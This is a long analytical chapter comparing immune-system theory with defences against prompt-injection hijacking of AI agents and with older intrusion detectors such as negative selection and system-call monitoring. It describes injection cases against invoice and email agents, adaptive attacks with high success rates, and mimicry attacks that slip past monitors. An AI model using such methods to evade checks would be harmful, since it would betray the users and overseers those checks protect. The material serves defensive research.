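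The older theory still holds for the selection of lymphocytes. The body removes T cells and B cells that react strongly to self, and transplant doctors still match donors to recipients and suppress the T cells that attack foreign tissue. People whose thymus makes little insulin, and so removes fewer of the T cells that react to it, are more likely to develop autoimmune diabetes.

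## Origin, departure from the task, and harm as three tests for hijacking

There are three possible tests for hijacking: where a text came from, whether the agent has left its user's task, and whether it is about to cause damage. The second and third both concern the agent's behaviour, but they can give different results. An agent that stops halfway through processing invoices to look up the weather has left its task but hurt nobody, while one that deletes an archive because its user named the wrong folder is doing exactly what it was asked and may destroy years of records.

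### The three definitions

The origin test assesses an input, or an action based on it, by where the input came from. It flags any instruction whose source has no authority to instruct the agent, however reasonable the instruction is.

The task test checks whether an action serves what the user asked for. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, give a precise version: an instruction passes if it helps to achieve at least one thing the user requested. They ask "Does this serve the intended tasks?" instead of "Is this harmful?" because an attacker's instruction may look innocent on its own. Another version compares the action with the agent's normal behaviour in earlier runs. It doesn't require interpreting the user's request, but it may flag legitimate actions when the user requests something new.

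The harm test judges an action by the damage it does or could do, whoever asked for it. A system can apply it in advance, for example by refusing payments above a limit, or afterwards, by looking for lost files and missing money.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking assistant for which the three tests give different results. The user asks it to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe says to bake at 350°F, which is an outside instruction that serves the task and harms nobody. If the recipe page also tells the assistant to pay with a particular card, that instruction serves the task too, since the ingredients need paying for, but a stranger is now deciding how to spend the user's money. In a third case, the assistant adds a skillet to the basket because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. The assistant has gone beyond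 its task, but the origin test does not flag the purchase because no outsider ordered it.

Combining the tests takes care. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a double failure: the instruction comes from a source without authority, and the action does not serve the user's objective. This definition clears the baking instruction, as it should, but it also clears the choice of card, which they themselves call a security violation. Their formula for a secure action has the same gap. Leaving aside its conditions on the overall objective and on data flows, let S mean that the action serves the task and A that every source behind the instruction has authority. The formula requires

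S and (A or S),

which is logically the same as S alone. The clause about authority can never change the verdict, so a system that wants to catch the card has to check authority separately, even when the action fits the task.

### Their counterparts in immunology

The origin test resembles Burnet's theory that the body attacks what is foreign. A scan for suspicious wording is closer to Janeway's theory that the body recognizes patterns common to microbes, because it checks features of the text regardless of who wrote it.

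The harm test resembles Matzinger's danger theory. The resemblance is closest when the test detects damage that has already happened, because Pradeu and Cooper consider the theory clearer and easier to test when it is about damage rather than danger. A rule that blocks a payment because it might do damage has no equally clear counterpart in the theory.

The task test doesn't fit either theory neatly, because bodies aren't assigned tasks. The version based on normal behaviour has a history in computer immunology. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, proposed treating a computer's normal behaviour as self and abnormal behaviour as nonself. They kept Burnet's vocabulary but changed his criterion, since a program with no foreign code would count as nonself once it began to act oddly. This isn't Matzinger's criterion either, because odd behaviour can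 be harmless. The closest idea in immunology is probably Grossman and Paul's proposal that lymphocytes respond to sudden change.

### The case for origin

The argument for judging by origin has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A hijacking needs an instruction from someone with no authority over the agent.
2. Software outside the model knows by which channel each text arrived, and the text cannot change that record.
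3. Therefore, denying authority by channel stops hijacking.

The first premise rests on people's roles. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) argues that a web page's author may decide what the page contains, and a tool provider may return data, but neither role gives them authority to redefine the user's task.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, add a reason to look at authority instead of the action. For each of the 45 attacker goals in AgentDojo and WASP, a similar benchmark for web agents, one of them devised a plausible situation in which a real user would ask for the same thing. Moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000, for example, could be a theft or a house deposit paid within a daily transfer limit. Because the scenarios are invented, they don't show how common such legitimate requests are, but they do show that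 the action alone doesn't always identify an attack.

The second premise is the argument's main strength. A web page can present a sentence as coming from an administrator, and a model may treat it that way, but the harness's record will still show that the sentence came from a web page. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the channel is a reliable guide to authority.

The first premise is the most open to doubt, because a false statement may work as well as an instruction. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts the user's task instead of replacing it. In one, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the authorised total as $1,074.99. Across five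 undefended models, none of them among the newest, false statements about the current facts succeeded 18.6% of the time, false statements about the rules 21.2%, and attacks that openly stated the attacker's aim 15.0%.

A defender of the origin test can widen the premise, as Zhang and colleagues do, by counting planted content as an attack whenever it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, a buyer may say why they want a refund, but may not set the amount. This makes the premise defensible, but the system then needs information about who has authority over each decision, in addition to the record of channels.

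### The case for behaviour

The rival argument starts from what an attacker must eventually achieve:

1. Only actions do damage.
2. Actions are fewer and more structured than texts.
3. Behaviour is harder to forge than data.
4. Therefore, checking actions prevents damage, even if nobody recognises the text behind them.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) used the first and third premises in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* to explain why they watched the requests that running programs make to the operating system instead of scanning the data sent to those programs. An O'Reilly article applies similar reasoning to agents: "the injection isn't the breach; the action is". The first premise holds as long as a reply to the user counts as an action, because a false summary can lead users to do the damage themselves.

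The article illustrates the second premise with an agent that approves invoices. Each approval is a tool call with a vendor and an amount, and a short program checks both. The program accepts only registered vendors, sends anything above $10,000 to a person and refuses anything above $50,000. It refuses an invoice for $1.2 million, however persuasive the text that prompted it. The program doesn't have to interpret that text, and the check doesn't rely on a second model that an attacker might also fool.

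A limit on amounts cannot check free-form content, such as the body of an email, which is where the harm lies in 38 of Zhang and colleagues' 90 cases. Structured checks can also rely on outdated information. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that let planted text make an agent send customer data to an outside server. According to O'Reilly, the server's domain had expired but was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, so the traffic passed every control as legitimate.

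The third premise is the most doubtful. Forrest and colleagues report that attackers learned to make a hijacked program's behaviour look normal, though they also note practical obstacles to this. The premise seems weaker for agents than for the programs Forrest's group studied, because an agent chooses its actions partly in response to what it reads. Someone who can write that text therefore also has some control over what the agent does. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) examines injections whose aims stay close to the user's task and which may include appropriate work alongside the violation.

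Even if all its premises are true, this argument doesn't decide between the task test and the harm test. Siu and colleagues' legitimate twins are a problem for the harm test, because the same transfer can be theft or ordinary business. An example in *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a problem for the task test. A user asks an agent to handle requests for a report, and one request comes from outside the company. Sending the report serves the stated task, but the user would have wanted to approve it first. The paper calls such an action "task-aligned but user-misaligned".

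### Verdicts on the six invoice cases

The table uses the simplest form of each test. The origin test flags any instruction that does not come from the user or the company's own systems. The task test flags a tool call that does not serve the user's request. The harm test flags a call that would send confidential data outside the company, destroy records or exceed a payment limit.

| Case | Hijacking? | Origin test | Task test | Harm test |
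|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary invoice | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: hidden order to email the customer list | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| C: fraudster's account number, no instruction | Yes | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |
| D: the order from B, in the company's shared folder | Yes | Pass (wrong) | Flag | Flag |
| E: supplier's harmless request about the payment reference | No | Flag (wrong) | Pass | Pass |
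| F: user's mistaken order to delete the archive | No | Pass | Pass | Flag (wrong as a sign of hijacking, but useful) |

All three tests miss case C. The origin test misses it because there is no instruction to flag. Extending that test to every fact from outside would catch the false account number, but would also flag case A, because genuine suppliers also print account numbers on their invoices. The task test passes the payment because paying invoices is the task. Using normal behaviour as the standard could flag the unfamiliar account, but would also stop payment to a supplier that had really changed banks. The harm test misses the case because the amount is ordinary and the damage becomes visible only when the real supplier asks for its money.

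Comparing the account number with a trusted record of suppliers' accounts would catch case C. Whether the false number counts as an injection under Zhang and colleagues' definition also depends on such a record. The invoice has no authority over the account number if the user has told the agent to rely on the company's register, but if the user has told it to take the number from the invoice, Zhang and colleagues would call the false number misinformation.

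The origin test misses case D because the folder is trusted and the thief is using a colleague's account. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the related example of an attacker inside the organisation who emails an instruction, and notes that trusting a source does not authorise every instruction it contains. A stricter origin test, under which only the user's own messages can instruct the agent, would catch case D but would also prevent the agent from carrying out some ordinary requests. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who says "Complete my to-do list tasks", where the list includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries.

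Case E raises the same problem, but the input was written by an outsider, the supplier. The supplier has no general authority over the agent, but the user has told the agent to follow requests of this kind. A test that checks only the channel cannot take that permission into account.

In case F, the harm test raises an alarm that would mislead an investigator looking for an attack, but would save the archive. The other two tests correctly find no hijacking, but relying on them alone would let the archive be deleted.

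The task test makes the fewest mistakes in the table, but this result rests on the assumption that it is always clear whether an action serves the request. Judging this is often the hardest part of applying the test when the request is as vague as "pay the invoices".

### Where the analogy with immunity breaks

An instruction's authority depends on who gave or approved it, which the text alone can't establish. The words "send the customer list" are the same whether the managing director or a thief wrote them. A lymphocyte's receptor, by contrast, binds to a molecule's shape, which is a physical property of the molecule. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an emailed refund request that says the department head has approved it. If that is true, the agent should act on the request, even though news of the approval came from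 outside.

They also wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection classifiers barely distinguished the two versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers received only the emails, but whether a reply was appropriate depended on what the user had asked for. A more capable classifier given only the emails would still lack that information.

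Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show more generally that if a genuine request and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent after every check it can make, it must act on both with the same probability, p. It then carries out the fraud with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so no policy can reduce both. The proof does not show how often such pairs occur. A telephone call to the supplier would distinguish the two requests in many such pairs, but would make the agent less autonomous.

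People can also disagree about authority. Two annotators checked Zhang and colleagues' draft cases, and they agreed least often (84.7% of the time) on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision against the attacker. Weng and colleagues point out that one user may accept a disclosure that another would forbid.

A second difference is that an attacker can study the defence. Pathogens also evolve ways round immunity, but by blind variation over generations. *The Future of Biologically-Inspired Security* (Somayaji, Locasto and Feyereisl, 2007) reports a panel discussion in which some participants thought biological attacks were easier to repel because they lack intelligence. Others replied that diseases can be very hard to defeat, and the panel reached no consensus. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, fixed emails made an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an unauthorised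 reply in 0.67% of cases. An adaptive automated attacker that knew the assistant's instructions, and had three series of up to 15 attempts, succeeded in 96.7%.

A body can also tolerate losses that a company cannot, because it replaces dead cells, while nobody can recall a sent email. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) identify a related difference as probably the most important limit of the analogy: immune systems serve survival and do not protect secrets. In case B the thief copies the customer list and leaves the original intact, so a harm test modelled too closely on tissue damage would miss the theft.

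Finally, immune systems evolved under selection across populations. People differ in the molecules that display fragments of a pathogen to their T cells, so an infection that evades one person's defences may fail against another's. This variation protects the population even when individuals die, but similar variation among agents could still leave an individual company exposed. Agents may lack even that population-level protection, since many companies use the same model and different models can share a weakness. The emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

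## Negative selection: computer detectors trained to recognise nonself

In the thymus, negative selection deletes T cells that react to the body's own tissues. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) adapted this process to detect computer viruses. According to Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System*, this was the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Most virus detectors of the time searched for code from known viruses, so they missed new ones. Negative selection needs no examples of viruses, only a clean copy of the data to protect and random strings.

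### The algorithm

1. Cut the protected data, such as a program file, into strings of equal length. These strings are self.
2. Generate a random string of the same length.
3. Compare it with every self string. Two strings match if they have the same symbols in at least r neighbouring positions. Discard the random string if it matches any self string.
4. Otherwise keep it as a detector, and repeat until there are enough detectors.
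5. From then on, regularly compare the detectors with the protected data. A match means that something has changed.

Forrest and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the 16-bit string 1011011100110000, which they cut into four self strings: 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. They set r to 2, so two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. They discard the first random string, 1000, because it has the same last three digits as 0000, and the second, 1100, because it has the same last two. The third, 1101, agrees with 1011 in the first and last positions, but these are not neighbours. It doesn't match any other self string either, so it becomes a detector.

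If a virus changes 0000 to 0001, the detector matches the altered string in the last two positions and the program reports a change. If the virus changes 0000 to 0010, the detector differs from the altered string in every position, so the program misses the change. Generating more random strings would not help, because 1101 is the only four-digit string that matches none of the self strings. This detector catches eight of the twelve possible nonself strings. Researchers later called the other four (0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010) holes, meaning nonself strings that no valid detector can match.

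The method also can't detect deletions, because a missing string leaves nothing to match. It works only if the data are clean at the start, and it suits data that rarely change.

### The cost of finding detectors

Let m be the number of symbols in the alphabet (two for binary data) and l the length of each string. The probability that two random strings match is approximately

P_M ≈ m^(−r) × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

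For 32-bit strings and r = 8, P_M is about 0.05, so one detector matches about one random string in twenty.

A set of N_R detectors misses a random change only if every detector misses it. The probability of a miss, P_f, is therefore (1 − P_M)^N_R, which is close to e^(−P_M × N_R) when P_M is small. Solving for the number of detectors gives

N_R = −ln P_f / P_M

A user who accepts a 10% chance of a miss needs 46 detectors. The formula does not include the size of the protected file, so in theory 46 detectors are enough for a file of any size.

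The expense lies in finding them. A random string becomes a detector only if it fails to match each of the N_S self strings, which happens with probability (1 − P_M)^N_S. The number of random strings needed is therefore

N_R0 = N_R / (1 − P_M)^N_S

Each additional self string raises this number by about 5%. These increases compound, so the number doubles with every 13 or 14 strings. Forrest and colleagues checked the formula on random data. They replaced one self string with a random one and counted how often 46 detectors caught the change, averaging over 1,000 trials for each size of self.

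| Self strings | Random strings needed, predicted | Random strings needed, measured | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 69 | 91.5% |
| 32 | 239 | 240 | 90.1% |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 | 87.6% |
| 96 | 6,458 | 6,618 | 87.0% |
| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 | 84.3% |

The last row is for protecting only 512 bytes. By the formula, protecting a kilobyte would take about 24 million random strings. The detection rate also fell below the predicted 90.6% as self grew, probably because the few strings that survive so many comparisons are similar and detect the same changes.

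A designer can avoid the exponential growth by making the matching rule stricter as self grows. The number of random strings is lowest when P_M is about 1/N_S, and at that value it grows only in proportion to N_S. But a stricter detector matches fewer strings, so the system needs more detectors.

Forrest and colleagues saw some benefit in the difficulty of generating detectors, since an intruder who altered a file would struggle to generate a new set to hide the change. They also proposed giving every computer its own detectors, so that one computer might catch a change that another missed. They estimated that a hundred computers with one detector each would catch at least 98% of changes.

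Real viruses were easier to detect than random changes. Forrest and colleagues infected a program file of 655 self strings with a simple virus called Timid, which altered many strings at once. With r = 9, two detectors caught the infection 73% of the time and ten caught it in every trial. Finding ten detectors took 7,274 random strings, whereas the formula gives about a hundred million. The formula assumes that self is random, but program code is full of regularities, which apparently allowed far more random strings to serve as detectors.

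### LISYS and familiar connections

Network traffic changes much more than a program file does. In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest adapted negative selection to such traffic in a system called LISYS. They defined self as the connections that normally occur between pairs of computers. A 49-bit string represents each connection by its source address, destination address and service, such as email. The string doesn't include the content the computers send each other.

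LISYS creates detectors continually. It exposes each new detector to live traffic for several days and deletes it if it matches anything. A detector that survives raises an alarm only after it matches several times within a limited period. If nobody confirms the alarm within a day, the system treats it as false and deletes the detector. Hofmeyr and Forrest compare this confirmation to the second signal in immunology. They considered asking the operator to report false alarms instead, but an intruder able to forge such reports could have taught the system to tolerate an attack.

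To reduce the number of holes, each computer rearranges the 49 bits in its own random order before matching, so a string that is a hole on one computer may match a detector on another. This imitates the variation between people's immune systems.

Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS on records from 50 computers in a university department, with 100 detectors per computer and r = 12. The records covered 2.3 million connections over 50 days, but they removed web servers, file servers and similar sources, which constantly deal with new computers and so have no stable self. This left 1.5 million connections but only 3,900 distinct strings. They used the first 43 days for training and the last seven to count false alarms. LISYS raised 74 false alarms a day when a single match was enough to trigger an alarm. Requiring ten matches reduced this to 8, and adding the operator's confirmation reduced it to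 4. LISYS detected all eight test incidents. Seven were real, mostly probes for weak points, and one was simulated.

Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, investigated which parts of LISYS were responsible for these results. They recorded 62 days of traffic on a smaller network, inserted five attacks, and compared LISYS with a plain list. The list contained the 860 distinct connection packets from the first 30 days, and anything not on it set off an alarm. The list caught 97.7% of attack packets but caused 101.7 false alarms a day, while LISYS caught 61.4% and caused 4.1 false alarms a day. LISYS was also unreliable on small attacks. It flagged at least one packet of a denial-of-service attack in 119 of 120 runs, but it flagged any part of a twelve-packet attack on the firewall in only one run.

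They then added some of LISYS's other features to the list. With approximate matching and feedback from an operator, the list caught between 80% and 98% of attack packets at around 20 false alarms a day. LISYS was still better for anyone who wanted fewer than ten false alarms a day. When they instead removed features from LISYS, its performance fell to nearly that of the improved list, and they attributed the small remaining difference to nonself detectors. Most of LISYS's advantage over the plain list therefore came from its safeguards against false alarms, which do not depend on negative selection.

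### Kim and Bentley's test on real traffic

Many attacks take place inside a connection whose addresses and service look ordinary, so Kim and Bentley used a broader definition of self in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*. They described each connection by 33 fields, including the number of packets and any errors in the opening exchange between the computers. Each field could take up to ten values, so a connection became a string of 33 digits.

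Their data covered 15 to 20 minutes of normal traffic and four simulated intrusions, such as password guessing. They chose one small class of the normal traffic, 192 outgoing connections to the port used for email. They generated detectors from 154 of these and kept the other 38 to measure false alarms.

With r = 4, the formulas predicted that 955 random strings would yield 535 detectors, enough to catch 80% of intrusions, but the program ran for a day without finding one. Kim and Bentley raised r to 9. The program then found a detector about every 70 seconds, but each one matched very few strings. After 20 hours they had 1,000 detectors. On average, these flagged less than 16% of the connections in each intrusion recording and 12.63% of the harmless connections, so an alarm was hardly any evidence of an attack.

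Kim and Bentley estimated that 80% detection would require 643,775,165 detectors, which their computer would have needed about 1,429 years to generate. They called this "a severe scaling problem". Their figure seems too high, since the formula gives about 71 million detectors and 160 years for the settings they report, but even 160 years is impractical. A broad definition of self makes the strings longer, so generating the detectors takes too much computation, while a narrow one like LISYS's leaves out the evidence of many attacks.

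They concluded that negative selection should filter out detectors that match self, and that another process should produce the candidates. In their later work, that process was an algorithm modelled on clonal selection, which evolved detectors to match recorded attacks. Using negative selection only as a filter is closer to the role of the thymus, which removes T cells that react to self but does not make the survivors effective. However, the algorithm needs examples of attacks, and one of the main attractions of negative selection had been that it did not need them.

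In *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008), Kim, Bentley and colleagues describe a reply by Balthrop and others, who criticised the jump from r = 4 to r = 9 and the ten-symbol alphabet. Kim and colleagues answer that the original experiments had raised r gradually and that 33 fields needed the larger alphabet, but they accept that the fault could lie in the representation and the matching rule rather than negative selection itself. Other groups had similar trouble with computing time. One virus detector built on the same principle caught up to 89% of infections in tests, but would have needed about 1.05 years to scan an 8-gigabyte disk.

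### Comparison with statistical methods

For years, researchers mostly compared new versions of negative selection with older ones. Stibor (2006) complained in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* that nobody compared these versions with established methods from statistics and machine learning. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) had made such a comparison in *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, using a version of the algorithm that other researchers had designed to avoid the scaling problems of strings. This version treats each connection as a point in space and each detector as a sphere that extends outwards until it touches self.

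The two statistical methods also learn from normal examples alone. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the normal data. A Parzen window estimates how densely normal examples cluster around a new point and flags the point if the density is too low. Stibor and colleagues also tried a simple alternative that stores every normal example and flags anything that isn't close to one.

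They tested all four on 20 random samples from a well-known collection of network records from 1999. Each sample had 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks, and each connection had 41 features.

| Method, at its best setting | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Negative selection with spheres | 2.66% | 0.00% |
| One-class support vector machine | 99.78% | 0.05% |
| Parzen window | 99.93% | 0.00% |
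| Stored normal examples | 100% | 0.00% |

The false alarm figures are less impressive than they look, because Stibor and colleagues measured them on the same normal connections they had used for training. A method that stores those connections can't flag them, so its false alarm rate is weak evidence of how it would handle new harmless traffic. The low detection rate for negative selection is still a serious failure. The algorithm was supposed to add spheres until they covered an estimated 99% of nonself, but it stopped after an average of about 1.4 spheres. It estimates coverage from random points, and in 41 dimensions nearly all of these probably lie far from any real traffic, where one or two large spheres can cover them. Attacks closer to normal traffic remain outside the spheres and go undetected.

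Stibor, Mohr and colleagues found in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (2005) that negative selection on numerical data needed examples of both normal and abnormal cases to become accurate, whereas the support vector machine needed only normal ones. Stibor concluded overall that negative selection is unsuitable for detecting intrusions or other anomalies.

Ji and Dasgupta (2006), in *Applicability issues of the real-valued negative selection algorithms*, replied that many of the reported problems came from improper use or also affected other methods. Dasgupta had helped to develop the version with spheres. Stibor and Timmis, in *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection*, found too little support for the claim that the method could compete with support vector machines.

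### Removing the detectors

Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, later greatly reduced the computation that negative selection on strings requires. They showed that a program can classify strings exactly as a full set of detectors would, without generating any detectors. The program uses the self strings to build an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it.

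The idea is easiest to see with r-chunk detectors, a variant in which each detector specifies only r neighbouring symbols. A system with every valid detector of this kind flags a string exactly when the string contains a piece of length r that no self string has in the same position. Checking for unfamiliar pieces therefore gives the same answer as searching through the detectors. In the four-digit example, this method catches 0010 because no self string ends in 10. The string 1000 remains a hole because all its pieces occur in self. Forrest and colleagues noted in 1994 that a virus made entirely of segments of the protected program would similarly escape detection.

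Building the automaton takes time proportional to |S| × l × r × |Σ|, where |S| is the number of self strings and |Σ| is the size of the alphabet. Doubling the number of self strings from 128 to 256 therefore doubles the building time, whereas the 1994 method would need about 730 times as many random strings. Checking a new string takes time proportional to its length.

The new algorithms made a fairer test possible. *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) compared string-based negative selection with three other kinds of method on 14 real-world datasets. Negative selection performed slightly better on average than each of the others. Stibor's general verdict was therefore too broad, at least for sequences of symbols. The result does not support the version with spheres, which uses a different representation.

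### Unfamiliar does not mean harmful

Faster algorithms still rely on the assumption that nonself indicates an intrusion. Kim and colleagues call this assumption possibly the most controversial problem with negative selection, because it may make a high false alarm rate inevitable.

Computation was no obstacle for the plain list in Glickman and colleagues' experiment. It recognised every packet absent from the training data, with no holes or missing detectors, and caused about a hundred false alarms a day. The network carried about 6,700 connection packets a day, so the false alarm rate was only about 1.5%, but someone would still have had to investigate each alarm. LISYS produced fewer false alarms almost entirely because it was made less sensitive to nonself or because a person was asked whether the unfamiliar traffic mattered.

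Some attacks also match self. In the same experiment, 2.3% of attack packets were identical to normal packets from the training period, so even a perfect detector of nonself would have missed them. The proportion depends on how much information the definition of self includes. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may use the same computers and service as the real employee, in which case LISYS's 49-bit strings would be identical for both. The invoice agent faces both problems, since a new supplier's first invoice is unfamiliar but harmless, while the planted order in case D comes from a familiar folder.

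Self also changes. People install software, replace computers and begin to work with new companies. In the final week of Hofmeyr and Forrest's records, 137 new connections appeared in traffic they considered normal, even though they had already removed the most changeable sources. To keep up, LISYS constantly replaces old detectors with new ones trained on recent traffic. But if an attack is under way during training, the system deletes the new detectors that match it. Hofmeyr and Forrest thought the loss would be small, because attacks are rare and other detectors would already be in place. That reasoning is weaker for an intruder who stays for months, since the older detectors eventually die and their replacements are trained on traffic in which the intruder's connections count as self.

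## Intrusion detection from the normal behaviour of programs

Negative selection suits stored files that rarely change, but intruders do their damage through running programs, whose activity changes from moment to moment. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked for a feature of running programs that stays constant in ordinary use and changes during an attack. In their new definition, "self is treated synonymously with normal behavior", so an intruder's code would count as self if it did only what the program normally does.

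### System calls and the sliding window

A system call is a request from a running program to the operating system. A program can calculate without system calls, but it needs them to open or change a file, send data over a network or start another program. Forrest and colleagues monitored only privileged programs, which have full control of the computer. These programs are the most useful to an intruder and also the most predictable. Most earlier detectors monitored users, whose habits change, whereas a program such as a mail server repeats a few tasks all day.

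They recorded only the order of a program's calls and ignored the values passed with them, such as the name of the file to open. Their worked example starts from this normal trace:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here mmap makes a file's contents available in memory, and getrlimit returns the limit on how much of a resource the program may use. The detector slides a window of four calls along the trace and records which calls follow each call and at what distance.

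| Call | Next call | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | none |

Suppose that in a later run the fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four pairs in the new trace are missing from the table:

- open, with open three places later
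- read, with open two places later
- open, with open immediately after it
- open, with getrlimit two places later

A trace of eight calls contains 18 such pairs (seven adjacent, six at a distance of two and five at a distance of three), so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

Unlike negative selection, this method stores what is normal and flags everything else, so it doesn't have to generate random detectors.

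### The sendmail experiment

The main test used sendmail, a complex program that sends and receives email. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages to cover its ordinary uses, including long and short messages, encrypted files, forwarded mail and mail that bounced. Sendmail made more than 1.5 million system calls to handle them, but with a window of six, the table of normal pairs had only about 1,500 entries. Almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail because their mismatch rates against its table were about 5% to 32%.

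They then recorded four successful attacks, two failed ones and one ordinary fault. One of the successful attacks was on the printing program lpr, and they compared it with a separate table for that program.

| Event | What happened | Mismatch rate, window of six |
|---|---|---|
| sunsendmailcp | A local user could gain full control | 4.1% |
| syslog (four runs) | The attacker's code ran with full control | 1.5% to 4.2% |
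| lprcp | The attacker overwrote a file through lpr | 1.4% |
| decode | An outsider could change some files | 0.3% |
| sm5x | The attack failed | 1.7% |
| sm565a | The attack failed | 0.4% |
| Forwarding loop | Two accounts forwarded mail to each other endlessly | 1.8% |

All seven events produced mismatches, but the more harmful events did not always have higher mismatch rates. The forwarding loop, a configuration mistake that can slow computers down but involves no attacker, had six times the mismatch rate of the decode attack. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the decode attack would also go off for the loop. An alarm set just above the loop's rate would miss decode, lprcp, both failed attacks and one of the four syslog runs. Using counts instead of percentages doesn't help, since the loop had 58 mismatches and decode had 24.

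Forrest and colleagues wanted faults to deviate from normal less than attacks do. They reported that the loop deviated less than every attack except decode and lpr, but the weakest syslog run was also an exception. They couldn't measure false alarms in this experiment, because they had added every pair from the normal messages to the table.

### False alarms in a working printing system

In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) measured false alarms in everyday use. They recorded 2,766 print jobs run through the lpr program over two weeks on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their detector now stored whole sequences of ten calls and scored each new sequence by the number of positions where it differed from the closest normal sequence.

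Hofmeyr and colleagues trained the detector on 700 jobs and made it just sensitive enough to catch the lprcp attack. The detector raised about one false alarm per hundred jobs, or two a day. Training on 1,400 jobs halved the rate. They called these results tentative because they had tested one program against one attack.

They investigated several of the false alarms and found something unusual behind each. One print job was so large that lpr ran out of disk space for its log, and in another case a computer lacked a file that lpr needed to reach the printing service. They argued that such alarms are not really false, because an administrator would want to know about the problem. That is reasonable for someone who maintains the printers, but someone looking for an intruder would still waste time on these alarms.

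The disk-space alarm illustrates the paper's distinction between normal and legal behaviour. When lpr runs out of disk space, it may run code that its programmers wrote for that situation, which is legal but not normal. The detector is designed to learn only normal behaviour because some attacks make a program use legal functions that it rarely needs.

### One program, two profiles

Hofmeyr and colleagues also recorded lpr at the University of New Mexico, where it ran on the same operating system. The two profiles had only 141 sequences of six calls in common, which made up 29% of the MIT profile and 40% of the New Mexico one. A program's normal behaviour evidently depends on where and how people use it, as well as on its code.

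This helps defenders because an attacker who wants to look normal must know what is normal at the chosen site, and studying the program's source code isn't enough to learn that. An attack tailored to MIT's profile might look abnormal in New Mexico.

The experiment showed that the profiles differ, but it did not test a tailored attack. Both profiles caught the original lprcp attack through nearly the same sequences, since all 16 that were unfamiliar at New Mexico were among the 17 unfamiliar at MIT. In their 2008 review, Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly investigated how far such differences defeat attackers in practice. An attack that used only the 141 sequences common to both profiles would go undetected at either site.

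### Attacks that look normal

Like LISYS, the 1996 detector would probably miss an intruder who used someone else's account, because the privileged programs would run as usual.

The detector can also miss an attack if its window is too short. Early experiments suggested that it needed a window of at least six calls, but nobody knew why. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced the number to a single recording of the decode attack. The shortest unfamiliar sequence in that recording was six calls long, while every other recording contained a shorter one. They then made artificial data containing unfamiliar sequences of two to nine symbols, whose shorter pieces all occurred in the training data. The detector found a sequence only if its window was at least as long as the sequence. A second detector, which estimated how probable each symbol was after the preceding ones, found all the sequences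 even with shorter windows.

A defender can't choose a safe window length from normal data alone, because the sequences that matter appear only during attacks. Tan and Maxion also pointed out that nobody had shown the attack caused the six-call sequence. It could have been normal behaviour that was missing from the training data, in which case the detector caught that recording by luck.

In a mimicry attack, the attacker pads the harmful calls with others that have no effect, so that the whole series looks normal. In one published case, 128 extra calls hid an attack of eight calls. The 2008 review lists several obstacles for the attacker, who has to insert a long piece of code into the program and know the site's normal profile. The first stage of the break-in may also produce unfamiliar sequences. But researchers had since automated much of the work. Forrest and colleagues conceded that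 an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor if it is the only defence.

Attackers can also keep the order of the calls and change only the values passed with them. For example, a program that normally opens a file and writes to it still does so, but the file is now the password file. The attacker doesn't need to pad the sequence with extra calls, and a detector that ignores values cannot detect the change.

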